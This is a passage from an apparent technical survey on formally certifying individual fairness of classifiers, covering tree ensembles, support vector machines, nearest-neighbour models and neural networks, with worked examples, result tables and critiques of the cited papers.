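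The evidence on which type of forest is easiest to verify is mixed. The same paper found that random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees, which are trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In Ranzato and Zanella's tests on images of handwritten digits, a random forest of 50 trees of depth 10 took 4,353 seconds, and a boosted model of the same dimensions took one second. On Sensorless, though, a boosted model with only 30 trees of depth 7 took almost seven hours. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that boosted trees of the kind they used, which apply the same split across an entire level, have more reachable leaves.

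A few inputs can account for much of the total running time. With 25 boosted trees of depth 7, Silva took 0.82 seconds per input on average and settled 99.79% of inputs within half a minute, but the slowest took 23 minutes. Silva therefore has a time limit for each input, one second by default. When it reaches the limit, it stops and returns the labels it hasn't yet excluded. Ranzato and colleagues note that this answer is still sound, but it may include labels that no similar person receives. The analyst then has neither a certificate for that person nor a counterexample.

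A range is the clearest way to report such cases. Ranzato and Zanella give a stability of 35.3% ± 2.1% for one forest of 50 trees on the digits, where the margin represents images whose stability Silva couldn't determine within a second.

It can also be worth running a second verifier, because two complete verifiers that finish on the same forest should agree on every person, and any disagreement would reveal a bug. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) lists VoTE as another complete tool for tree ensembles. When Ranzato and Zanella compared the two tools, robustness scores differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, and they couldn't explain why. But the accuracies differed as well, so the tools must have been analysing separately trained forests, whose robustness scores needn't match exactly.

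### What ordinary forests score

Ranzato and colleagues ran Silva on random forests that they had trained in the usual way, for accuracy alone. The table gives the certified fairness scores on the test sets.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Categorical | Noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8% | 91.7% | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Compas | 66.6% | 48.0% | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Crime | 81.0% | 86.2% | 31.83% | 32.08% |
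| German | 76.5% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Health | 85.3% | 7.8% | 47.7% | 2.9% |
| Average | 78.4% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 46.7% |

The conditional relation was tested only on Adult and German, where the forests score 84.75% and 91.5%. The averages give each dataset equal weight, so the 200 borrowers in German count as much as the 43,683 patients in Health.

Because the analysis is exact, a low score here is evidence of unfairness under the chosen relation, not of a weak verifier. Some counterexamples under noise may still have impossible values, such as fractional ages. On Compas, 549 of the 1,056 defendants have no certificate under the categorical relation. For each of them, changing only the recorded race to some other value would change the forest's prediction. The forest is therefore using race, although the other race may be one with few defendants in the data, where the trees had little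 to learn from.

The Health score of 7.8% is probably due more to the choice of relation than to any prejudice in the forest, because the categorical relation there also varies age group. Adult and German have the highest combined scores, but their forests are fair to most people partly because they give most people the same label, and their balanced accuracy is only 70.3% and 63.6%.

Voting among many trees doesn't reliably improve fairness. Ordinary single trees average 52.3% under the combined relation, somewhat more than the forests. On Health, a single tree scores 80.0%, compared with 2.9% for the forest, and is only 1.4 points less accurate. On German, the forest scores higher, at 90.0% compared with 57.5% for the tree.

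Most of these analyses were very fast:

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Categorical (ms per case) | Noise (ms per case) | Combined (ms per case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,427 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Compas | 147,219 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Crime | 14,148 | 0.12 | 2,025 | 2,028 |
| German | 5,743 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Health | 2,558,676 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 3.10 |

Certifying the entire Adult test set takes about half a second, so a lender could compute a certificate while an applicant waits. Trees trained for fairness are faster, at under 0.1 milliseconds per case. The number of leaves does not predict certification time well. The Crime forest has 1/180 as many leaves as the Health forest, but under noise it takes over 2,000 times as long per case. This is probably because nearly all of the original Crime features are numerical, so the noise relation varies about a hundred of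 them at once and makes a vast number of combinations reachable. When only the state varies, the same forest takes 0.12 milliseconds.

### The Crime anomaly

The slow analysis probably also explains the anomaly in the Crime scores, where 128 communities have a certificate under the combined relation but only 127 under the smaller noise relation.

The scores couldn't be in the wrong order if Silva had settled every case, which suggests that it reached a time limit on at least one. The average of two seconds doesn't prove this, since a few very slow cases that Silva eventually settled would give the same figure. The total times, 808 seconds under noise and 809 under the combined relation, are also consistent with a time limit. If one community needed almost exactly the permitted time, Silva could finish it just before the limit in one run and be cut off in the other, with hardly any effect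 on the total. The close match also makes it unlikely that the two scores come from separately trained forests.

Ranzato and colleagues report neither the time limit nor the number of undecided communities. The limit can't have been the default of one second, because the average time is higher. If it was a minute, which Ranzato and Zanella used in some of their earlier tests, at most 13 communities can have reached it under noise, because 14 would take 840 seconds, more than the total. The true score would then be between 31.8% and 35.1%. With a limit of ten seconds, up to 80 communities could be undecided, and the range would be much wider.

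An analyst can close part of the gap without further computation. If both runs used the same forest, all 128 communities with a certificate for the combined relation are also treated fairly under noise, so the true noise score is at least 32.08%. An analyst with the full results may get a higher bound by counting every community that either run certified.

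## Certifying support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers

The analysis of a decision tree loses no precision because a tree never adds features together. A support vector machine computes a long sum in which the same feature can appear thousands of times, so the dependency problem returns. Training selects some of the training examples, called support vectors, and gives each one a weight. The score of a new person z is then

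$$s(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, y_i \, k(x_i, z) - b,$$

where xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ its label (+1 or −1), αᵢ its weight and b a constant. The sign of the score is the predicted label. The function k, called the kernel, measures how much z resembles xᵢ. Three kernels are common:

- linear, k(x, z) = x · z, which multiplies the two people's values feature by feature and adds up the products;
- polynomial, k(x, z) = (x · z + c)ᵖ;
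- radial, k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which is 1 when the two people are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

SAVer evaluates this formula on an abstract value that represents the set of similar people. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* introduced the tool, and Pal and colleagues later extended it to fairness. SAVer replaces every addition, multiplication and exponential with a sound abstract counterpart, which produces an interval containing every similar person's score. If the interval is entirely above or entirely below zero, SAVer certifies the person. Otherwise it returns both labels.

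### Linear machines

Pal and colleagues give a toy machine with two features that range from −1 to 1. Its support vectors are (−0.5, 1) with label −1 and (0.5, −1) with label +1, both weights are 0.5, and b is 0. The score is

$$-0.5\,(-0.5 z_1 + z_2) + 0.5\,(0.5 z_1 - z_2) = 0.5 z_1 - z_2.$$

Suppose a person with features (0.8, −0.4) has a score of 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.2. Affine forms represent the features as 0.8 + 0.2ε₁ and −0.4 + 0.2ε₂. Each support vector contributes 0.4 + 0.05ε₁ − 0.1ε₂, so the total is 0.8 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.2ε₂. Its range is [0.5, 1.1], so SAVer certifies the person.

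Both ends of this interval are scores of actual points. The lower end is the score of (0.6, −0.2), the corner of the box with the lowest first feature and the highest second feature. So for a linear machine and a numerical tolerance, an interval that extends to both sides of zero always means that a real counterexample exists, and SAVer never raises a false alarm.

Categorical features are less straightforward because SAVer's conversion of one-hot values into a box can lose precision. It loses none for gender encoded as two bits. The standard training problem, as *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* states it, requires Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Bit j has weight Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ in the final score, and every training example has exactly one of the feature's bits set to 1, so the weights of those bits add up to Σ αᵢyᵢ, which is zero. The two gender bits therefore have weights w and −w. The box gives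 their joint contribution as [−|w|, |w|], and the two genders contribute exactly the endpoints of this interval. With three or more categories, the box can be too wide. If the weights are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, it allows a contribution of −0.2, although no category contributes less than −0.1.

### Curved kernels

A polynomial kernel involves multiplying affine forms, which adds an error term each time. In the four-vector toy machine from *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, the kernel is (x · z)², the person is at (5, 1), the tolerance is 1, and one support vector is (8, 7). The dot product is 47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂, and its square is

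$$2209 + 752\epsilon_1 + 658\epsilon_2 + (8\epsilon_1 + 7\epsilon_2)^2.$$

The last square lies between 0 and 225, so the analysis replaces it with 112.5 + 112.5ε_r. The printed calculation has 113 + 112ε_r, whose minimum is 1, because it treats ε₁² and ε₂² as equal to 1 when they can be as small as 0. Correcting this for all four support vectors widens the final range from [0.20, 3.07] to about [0.13, 3.25], which is still positive, so the certificate remains valid.

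With many support vectors, the errors pile up. Some support vectors raise the score and others lower it, so their true contributions largely cancel, but the errors always add. The small classifier from the background section, which uses the sign of 2x₁² + 2(2 + √2)x₂ + 1, has a parabola as its boundary. As a support vector machine, it is a combination of three squares:

$$-(1 - \sqrt{2}\,x_2)^2 + (1 - x_1 + x_2)^2 + (1 + x_1 + x_2)^2.$$

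On the box with x₁ from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 0, the squares leave accumulated errors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which total 1.25. The expanded form has only one square and leaves an error of 0.25.

An analyst could therefore expand a polynomial machine before analysing it. With a degree-3 kernel and the 103 features of Adult, the expanded form has 192,920 coefficients, which the analyst can compute once and reuse for every person. If only six features vary for a given person, the others are constants and at most 84 terms remain.

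A radial kernel has the same difficulty. Suppose there is one feature, γ is 1, and two support vectors with equal weights lie at 1 (label +1) and 1.4 (label −1). For similar people between 0 and 0.5, the first kernel value runs from 0.37 to 0.78 and the second from 0.14 to 0.44. Interval arithmetic subtracts the highest second value from the lowest first value and gets −0.08, so it can't certify that these people all receive the same prediction. But the lowest first value occurs at 0 and the highest second value at 0.5, so no one has both. Both kernel values rise together from 0 to 0.5, and the true score never falls below 0.22.

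### Scores on Adult, Compas and German

Pal and colleagues trained one support vector machine of each kind on each of the Adult, German and Compas datasets, choosing settings that gave high balanced accuracy. They ran the certification on the test sets, using affine forms for numerical features and the one-hot domain for categorical ones. They set the noise tolerance to 5% of each feature's range. The sensitive attribute was race for Compas and gender for the other two datasets.

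| Dataset | Kernel | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Noise | Categorical | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | linear | 84.6% | 75.6% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 91.6% |
| Adult | radial | 83.8% | 72.0% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Adult | polynomial | 83.9% | 76.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Compas | linear | 64.7% | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| Compas | radial | 64.5% | 63.1% | 94.4% | 97.5% | 89.3% |
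| Compas | polynomial | 64.3% | 63.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| German | linear | 79.0% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 94.5% | 81.5% |
| German | radial | 79.5% | 74.1% | 2.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| German | polynomial | 75.5% | 71.8% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 10.0% |

The tolerances differ, so only the categorical scores can be compared with those of the random forests. On Compas, where the ordinary forest scored 48.0%, the linear SVM is fair to 99.5% of defendants when race changes, though it is about two points less accurate. On Adult and German, the linear SVM is ahead by three or four points.

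The choice of abstract domain makes no difference to the linear machines, whose scores are the same even with plain intervals. This suggests that SAVer first rewrites a linear machine so that each feature appears once. For the radial machine on Adult, it matters enormously:

| Abstract domain | Noise | Categorical | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Intervals and one-hot domain | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
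| Affine forms | 94.8% | 42.4% | 37.2% |
| Affine forms and one-hot domain | 97.5% | 97.9% | 95.4% |

The classifier is the same in all four rows. Affine forms alone would have left an auditor with the impression that a change of gender might alter the prediction for most people, when more than 8,000 of them only lacked a certificate because the analysis included people with no gender, two genders or a fraction of one. (The one-hot domain also raises the noise score, although categories stay fixed under that relation. Pal and colleagues don't explain why.)

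The polynomial machine on Adult gets a combined certificate for only four or five of 15,060 people, probably because errors accumulate across support vectors, and any of the 30,162 Adult training examples can become one. German has only 800 training examples, and there the polynomial machine does much better under noise. The radial machine fails on German, probably for a related reason. A training setting called C limits the weight of each support vector, and Pal and colleagues used 10 on German but 0.05 on Adult and Compas, so a single support vector's error can count up to 200 times as much on German. They also used a γ five times as large there, which makes the kernel more sharply curved. When a radial machine can't be certified, it may be worth trying a smaller C and γ before concluding that the verifier is at fault.

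For the polynomial-kernel support vector machine on the German credit dataset, the analysis certifies 78.5% of borrowers under noise and 76.0% under a change of gender, so at least 54.5% are certified for each change separately. It certifies only 10.0% when both changes can happen together. Running the noise analysis twice, once for each gender, would probably help. The two runs together would cover exactly the same set of similar people, but gender would be fixed in each run.

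Speed may limit such repetition. Pal and colleagues measured 0.27 to 0.48 seconds for one pass of the affine analysis over a support vector machine trained on Adult. If certifying one person takes about as long, the entire Adult test set needs one to two hours on a single processor, while the forest took half a second.

### When the analysis cannot decide

An interval that extends to both sides of zero leaves two possibilities for a curved kernel: the machine treats the person unfairly, or the analysis is too coarse. A concrete counterexample would settle the matter. The corners of the box are a natural place to look, but there can be far too many to test them all, so Pal and colleagues use the affine form to choose one. The coefficient of each symbol indicates how strongly the corresponding feature moves the score, and in which direction. In the toy linear machine, for example, the coefficients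 over the whole input space are 0.5 and −1, so the second feature has twice the influence of the first. The search goes as follows:

1. Run the affine analysis on the box and read off the coefficients.
2. Move every feature to whichever end of its interval pushes the score towards the other label. For a category, set the most influential bit to 1 and the others to 0.
3. Classify the resulting corner. If its label differs from the person's, it is a counterexample.
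4. If not, cut the box in half along the most influential feature and repeat the search on both halves, until a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

For the parabola machine and a person at (0.5, −0.5), the score is about −1.91. If both features can vary by 0.5, their coefficients are 1 and 2 + √2. Both are positive, so the search raises both features and tests (1, 0). The score there is 3, so this single test proves unfairness.

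The harder case is the rectangle from the background section, with x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −1/(2 + √2) to 0. All four corners have positive scores, but the midpoint of the lower edge has a negative one. Pal and colleagues' search tests a lower corner, finds a score of 1, and cuts the rectangle into an upper and a lower half. No corner of either half has a negative score. The search then cuts the lower half at x₁ = 0, which turns the midpoint into a corner, and the next test finds that its score is −1.

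That last cut departs from step 4. The interval of x₁ is centred on zero, where the parabola is flat, so x₁ has a coefficient of zero and x₂ is always the more influential feature. A search that strictly followed step 4 would keep cutting the rectangle into thinner horizontal strips. It would test only points with x₁ = ±1, where the score is at least 1, so it would never find the counterexample. Cutting the widest interval every few rounds would avoid this problem.

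#### Lower and upper bounds

Certificates give a lower bound on the share of people for whom a classifier is fair, and counterexamples give an upper bound. For the support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, Pal and colleagues found counterexamples for 48 of the 200 borrowers in the German dataset, so it is fair for at most 152 of them, or 76%. The table gives both bounds for the combined relation. The search for counterexamples tested one corner of each person's box and did not split any boxes.

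| Dataset | Linear | Radial | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91.6% | 92.2% to 95.4% | 0.03% to 89.5% |
| Compas | 94.9% | 89.3% to 93.0% | 0.09% to 71.4% |
| German | 81.5% | 0.0% to 84.0% | 10.0% to 76.0% |

The bounds coincide for the linear support vector machines, so every person has either a certificate or a counterexample. This includes the defendants in the Compas dataset, where the box for race could have been too wide but evidently never changed a result.

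Pal and colleagues report two different certified shares for the support vector machine with a radial kernel on Adult. The table of certified scores lists 95.4%, while the table of bounds lists 92.2% as the certified share and 95.4% as the upper bound. The 92.2% figure is more likely to be right, because they describe the gap between the bounds as narrow, not zero. The range from 92.2% to 95.4% is safer to cite because it holds whichever table is correct.

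The range for the polynomial machine on Adult is too wide to be of much use, and its upper bound is probably too high. Pal and colleagues found few additional counterexamples when they allowed cuts down to about 3% of the region's original size, but substantially more when they allowed cuts down to 0.1%. Many counterexamples evidently occupy only small parts of the similar set.

The search also depends on the coefficients accurately reflecting each feature's effect. To check them, Pal and colleagues sampled thousands of points, recorded how often a change in one feature altered the label, and compared the resulting ranking of features with the one from the affine forms. The rankings agreed closely for the polynomial machine on Adult, even though its score intervals were useless. They agreed poorly for the polynomial machine on Compas, where the sampled ranking was closer to the one from permutation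 importance, a standard measure of how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled. The upper bound of 71.4% on Compas may be partly due to the search testing the wrong corners.

Splitting boxes could also raise the lower bound. The analysis is usually more precise on a smaller box, and by the rule for unions, a person can be certified once every piece of the similar set is certified. Pal and colleagues define the search only to look for counterexamples, but it already performs most of the steps of a verifier that both certifies and refutes.

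### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training data, finds the K stored examples closest to a new person, and outputs their most common label, so it has no score to bound. When the new person can be anyone in a set of similar people, the distance to each stored example becomes uncertain, and so does the list of neighbours.

The distances are easy to bound. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, derive the range for a person x, a stored example t and a tolerance εᵢ in each feature:

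$$\left[\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(|x_i - t_i| - \epsilon_i,\, 0)^2},\ \ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (|x_i - t_i| + \epsilon_i)^2}\,\right].$$

Each feature appears once in the distance, so the range is exact. To find the possible neighbours, the method takes the K-th smallest upper end and discards every stored example whose lower end is above it, since at least K others are certain to be closer. In the paper's illustration, K is 3 and there are five stored examples. The lower ends of their distance ranges are 25.4, 30.1, 35.3, 37.2 and 85.5, and the upper ends are 29.4, 34.1, 39.3, 41.2 and 90.5. The third-smallest upper end is 39.3, so the method discards the fifth example and keeps the other four as candidates.

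If three of the four candidates have the label "accept", any three of them include at least two acceptances, and the person gets a certificate. Now suppose that the first two are acceptances and the last two are refusals. A test that considers every choice of three candidates fails, because the first, third and fourth would give a majority for refusal. This failure is a false alarm, since the ranges show that the first two are always the closest, so only one of the three nearest can be a refusal.

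Even the order of the ranges doesn't contain all the information. Suppose there is one feature, the person is at 0 with a tolerance of 0.5, and two examples lie at 1 and 1.5. Their distances range over [0.5, 1.5] and [1, 2], which overlap, although the example at 1 is closer to everyone in the similar set. The dependency problem is back, because the two distances belong to the same person. Comparing squared distances directly removes it. If the person moves from x to x + δ, the difference between the squared distances to examples s and t is

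$$\|x - s\|^2 - \|x - t\|^2 + 2 \sum_i \delta_i (t_i - s_i).$$

The squares of δᵢ cancel, so the difference is linear in δ and its maximum over a box is easy to compute. In the example, the maximum is 1 − 2.25 + 0.5 = −0.75, which is below zero, so s is always closer.

This is a reason to expect more from zonotopes than from intervals, since affine forms track linear relationships. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2023), in *Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a sound abstract version of the nearest-neighbour algorithm that works with either domain, and applied it to individual fairness as well as robustness. A longer version followed in *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (2024). The code for the accompanying tool, kNAVe, is public in abstract-machine-learning's *Robustness Verification of k-Nearest Neighbors*. Like SAVer, kNAVe returns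 a set of labels guaranteed to include every label a similar person can get, and certifies the person if the set contains only one.

#### An exact method

Comparing examples two at a time still isn't enough for an exact answer. Suppose K = 3, two examples labelled "accept" lie at −0.1 and 0.1, two labelled "deny" lie at −2 and 2, and similar people range from −1.2 to 1.2. For someone at 1.2, the "deny" example at 2 is closer than either "accept" example, and for someone at −1.2, the "deny" example at −2 is. A method that uses only these pairwise comparisons must therefore allow for both "deny" examples being among the three nearest neighbours, although this doesn't happen for anyone in the range. If we split the range at 0, then within each half one of the "deny" examples is always farther away than both "accept" examples, so "accept" wins by two votes to one everywhere.

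Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, combine these two ingredients. They divide the space into hypercubes and build a graph that records which stored examples can be closer than which others to the similar set. The method is sound and complete, so if it cannot certify a person, some similar person receives a different label. They report that earlier methods left many stable cases uncertified, and that theirs certifies significantly more while remaining scalable. They developed it to certify robustness to attacks, but individual fairness is stability on the similar set, so the method also applies to any similarity relation whose similar sets it can represent.

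In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2020) divide the input space into cells whose points all have the same K nearest neighbours and therefore the same label. Their search starts from the cell that contains x and moves outwards until it reaches one with a different label, aiming to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. If that change is within the tolerance, the changed input is a counterexample, and the classifier is unfair to x.

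### When some training labels may be wrong

Every certificate so far applies to a fixed, trained classifier. But if past decisions were prejudiced, some of the labels in the training data are wrong, and a classifier can repeat that prejudice even if it treats similar people alike. Li and colleagues therefore assume that up to n training labels are wrong, without knowing which, and require the prediction to stay the same for every similar person and every way of correcting up to n labels. For 1,000 training examples, two possible labels and n = 10, there are more than 10²³ ways to correct the labels, too many to try individually.

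Nearest-neighbour classifiers make this manageable, because a wrong label doesn't affect any distances. The candidates for the K neighbours stay the same, and only their votes change. Let m be the number of candidates whose label differs from the prediction, and let v be the number of votes for the most common label among them. In the worst case all m are among the K neighbours, which leaves K − m votes for the prediction. Correcting one label can take a vote from the prediction and give it to its rival, so it changes the difference by two. The prediction is safe if

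$$v + 2n < K - m.$$

For instance, if K = 25 and four candidate neighbours are labelled "deny", the vote is 21–4 to accept. Eight wrong labels would narrow it to 13–12 without changing the decision, but a ninth would reverse it.

The labels also affect the choice of K. The usual way to choose K is cross-validation, which splits the training data into groups, predicts the labels in each group from the other groups, and keeps the K with the fewest errors. With uncertain labels, each K has a range of possible error rates. In an example from Li and colleagues, four values of K have error ranges [0.1, 0.2], [0.1, 0.3], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.3, 0.5]. The last two can be ruled out because their error rates are at least 0.3, while the first value's is at most 0.2. The person gets a certificate only if both remaining values of K pass the voting test.

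As printed, the calculation of these ranges accounts for wrong labels among an example's neighbours but overlooks a wrong label on the example itself. Correcting that label can change whether the prediction counts as an error. When two values of K have similar error counts, the analysis could therefore discard the one that would have been chosen. At most n examples are affected, so widening each range by n errors at both ends would fix the problem.

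In other respects the method is conservative. It allows for errors in any label, whereas prejudice against women would mostly cause women to be wrongly refused. Li and colleagues could try every correction of a single label on a small dataset of student performance. There, 58.5% of predictions stayed the same under these corrections and a change of gender, and the method certified 44.6%.

The table gives their results for the three familiar datasets, which they prepared in their own way. The tolerance is 1% of each feature's range.

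| Dataset | Protected attribute | Wrong labels allowed | Wrong labels only | With a change of attribute | With a tolerance as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | gender | 50 of 48,842 | 76.2% | 52.5% | 43.6% |
| Adult | race | 50 of 48,842 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 53.5% |
| Compas | gender | 10 of 10,500 | 95.0% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Compas | race | 10 of 10,500 | 95.0% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| German | gender | 10 of 1,000 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.0% |

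Certification took at most about five seconds per person. People who were not certified may or may not be treated unfairly, since the method returns only "certified" or "unknown". *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023), by the same three researchers, goes further on a related problem, in which someone may have tampered with the training data and the aim is to determine whether the prediction could change if up to n examples were removed. It first tries a quick certification that tracks only how many examples of each label are removed, not which ones. If that fails, it searches for a real violation. No one seems to have combined such a search with biased labels and similar people.

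The percentages for Adult and Compas are all multiples of 1/101, so each test sample probably contained only 101 people. Li and colleagues still compare demographic groups. On Adult, for example, they certify 66.7% of women who are not white and 33.3% of white women. They suggest that members of small groups have more distant neighbours, so a small change in their features has less effect on the list of neighbours. That may be true, but these percentages could also come from groups of only three people, which would be too small to support the comparison.

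The certificates also cover only a small number of wrong labels, about one in a thousand on Adult. If 1% of Adult's labels were wrong, there would be 488 wrong labels, nearly ten times as many as the certificates cover. Of the three datasets, Li and colleagues allowed for a 1% error rate only on German, where fewer than half of the predictions were certified even without any change to a person's gender or finances.

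## Certifying neural networks

Like a support vector machine, a neural network computes long sums in which the same feature appears many times. It also contains branches, like a forest. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, v), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

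*FairQuant* gives a small example, a network that decides whom to hire. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and gender g, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. Two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2s + 0.5g + 1.2e), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e),$$

and the employer hires anyone for whom 0.2h₁ − h₂ is above zero. A woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets 1.12 − 1.0 = 0.12, so the employer hires her. A man with the same record gets 1.22 − 1.7 = −0.48 and is turned away.

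The sum inside h₁ is positive for every applicant, so its ReLU never changes anything and an affine analysis stays exact. For h₂ the sum ranges from −1 to 1.8 among women, and the analysis has two options. It can split into a case where the sum is negative and a case where it is positive. With n such neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about a trillion for n = 40. Or it can enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines:

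$$0.643\,v \ \le\ \max(0, v)\ \le\ 0.643\,v + 0.643 \qquad \text{for } v \in [-1,\ 1.8].$$

The slope is 1.8/2.8, which makes the upper line touch the ReLU at both ends of the interval. An affine form represents the gap between the lines with a new error symbol. This error widens the ranges of the sums in the next layer, so more neurons there have ranges that extend to both sides of zero and need their own lines.

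### Dividing the proof between two parties

Ruoss and colleagues keep the networks small and split each one into two parts. A data producer trains an encoder f, which turns a person x into a latent representation z = f(x), a list of k numbers. A data consumer, perhaps another team or company, trains a classifier h on these representations, so the complete classifier is h(f(x)). A regulator supplies the similarity relation, and only the producer needs to know it.

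The producer trains the encoder to place similar people close together, so that no latent coordinate differs by more than some δ:

$$(x, x') \in S \ \Rightarrow\ \max_j |f_j(x) - f_j(x')| \le \delta.$$

For each training example, a gradient search looks for a similar person x′ whose representation is as far as possible from the example's. The training algorithm then adjusts the encoder to reduce this distance if it exceeds δ. A second term in the objective rewards representations from which an auxiliary classifier can predict the label, since otherwise the encoder could map everyone to the same point. The consumer trains h to predict the same label when the latent coordinates change by up to δ.

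Training gives no guarantee for a particular person, because the search may miss the worst x′. The certificate comes from two later proofs.

1. The producer computes the largest distance ε between z and the representation of anyone similar to x, again measured by the coordinate that differs most. All similar people then lie in a box around z that extends by ε in every direction.
2. The consumer proves that h gives every point in this box the same label.

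For the first proof, Ruoss and colleagues write the similar set and the encoder as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One-hot bits become variables that are 0 or 1 and sum to 1, and numerical tolerances become inequalities. A ReLU whose sum v lies between l < 0 and u > 0 gets an output variable r and a binary variable i that selects the case. In the standard encoding, the constraints are

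$$0 \le r \le u\,i, \qquad v \le r \le v - l\,(1 - i).$$

The constraints force r = v if i = 1 and r = 0 if i = 0. The program is therefore exact, and a solver can often discard large groups of cases at once. The solver runs once for each of the k latent coordinates, and ε is the largest result.

The second proof is easy when h is a logistic regression, as in most of the experiments. Inside the box, the score w · z + b can change by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|), so the label is constant if the score is further than that from the cut-off. (The published theorem refers to the "true label" of x, but its proof uses the predicted one. The experiments must have done the same, because the certified share is often higher than the accuracy.)

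#### What the box hides, and what it costs

The consumer receives only z and ε. Because ε captures the similarity relation's effect on this person, the consumer only has to complete an ordinary robustness proof. If the regulator changes the relation, the producer can recompute ε and the consumer can repeat the same check. Several consumers can also use one encoder for different predictions. But they all have to trust the producer, since an ε that is too small makes the certificate worthless. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fails if the producer is adversarial.

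Enclosing the encodings of similar people in a box loses precision. Suppose the encoder sends x to (0, 0) and the people similar to x to points (t, t), with t between −0.2 and 0.2. If the consumer's score is z₁ − z₂ + 0.3, they all score exactly 0.3. The box also contains (−0.2, 0.2), where the score is −0.1, so the second proof fails. The combination can therefore raise a false alarm even when each of the two proofs is exact. Using the largest radius for all coordinates loses more precision, which the producer could avoid by passing on the k separate radii the solver has already found.

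#### Results

The encoders had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons and a 20-dimensional latent space. The baseline uses the same architecture but was trained without the fairness term. The table covers the relation that allows numerical noise and a categorical change together. Law School, which does not appear in the earlier tables, concerns whether a student passes the bar exam.

| Dataset | Certified, baseline | Certified, fair encoder | Balanced accuracy, baseline | Balanced accuracy, fair encoder |
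|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 74.7% | 70.8% |
| Compas | 30.9% | 75.6% | 64.9% | 62.5% |
| Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| German | 68.0% | 95.5% | 69.2% | 49.8% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Ruoss and colleagues summarise the gain as "up to 72.6%", meaning the gain of 72.6 percentage points on Health. On German, the fair encoder is useless, because its balanced accuracy of 49.8% is no better than giving everyone the same label. On the other datasets, balanced accuracy falls by at most four points, a good result for such large gains.

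The gains probably overstate how much fairer the classifiers became. The box analysis is likely to raise more false alarms on the baseline, because its encoder was not trained to keep similar people close together. Training shrinks the boxes, which improves both the classifier and the precision of the proof, and the certified shares do not distinguish between the two effects.

Certification took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per case on average, depending on the dataset. For an encoder with 200 hidden neurons and 200 latent dimensions, the exact solver took 31.9 seconds and certified 92.6% of Adult under the noise relation. Letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Solving this program took 1.13 seconds and certified 91.4%, so the speedup seems worth the small drop in certification.

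Robust training by the consumer matters more when h is complicated. With logistic regression, it raised the certified share by at most about seven points. On Health, with a consumer network of two hidden layers, robust training raised the share from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained one Health encoder without information about the consumer's task, and certified between 86.1% and 98.4% of patients on each of five new tasks. On the task with the 98.4% rate, accuracy was 72.4%, slightly below the 72.5% that always predicting the same answer would achieve.

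### Images and statistical guarantees

Nobody can write "the same person with paler skin" as a tolerance on pixels. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, therefore define similarity through a generative model called Glow. Glow converts an image into a list of numbers and can convert the list back into exactly the same image. Averaging the lists for photographs labelled "pale skin", and subtracting the average for the rest, gives a direction a. The similar set is then a line segment in Glow's latent space,

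$$\{\, z + t\,a \ :\ |t| \le \epsilon \,\},$$

and decoding its points produces a series of faces with gradually changing skin tone.

Glow is far too large for a mixed-integer solver, so both proofs use randomised smoothing, the noise-based method that Yeom and Fredrikson applied to tabular data. The producer adds noise along the segment, encodes the noisy copies, and outputs the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. Sampling gives a bound d on how far this centre can move as t varies. The consumer's smoothed classifier returns the label that is most common under noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability at least p, and every other label has probability at most q, the label is constant within a radius of

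$$\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right),$$

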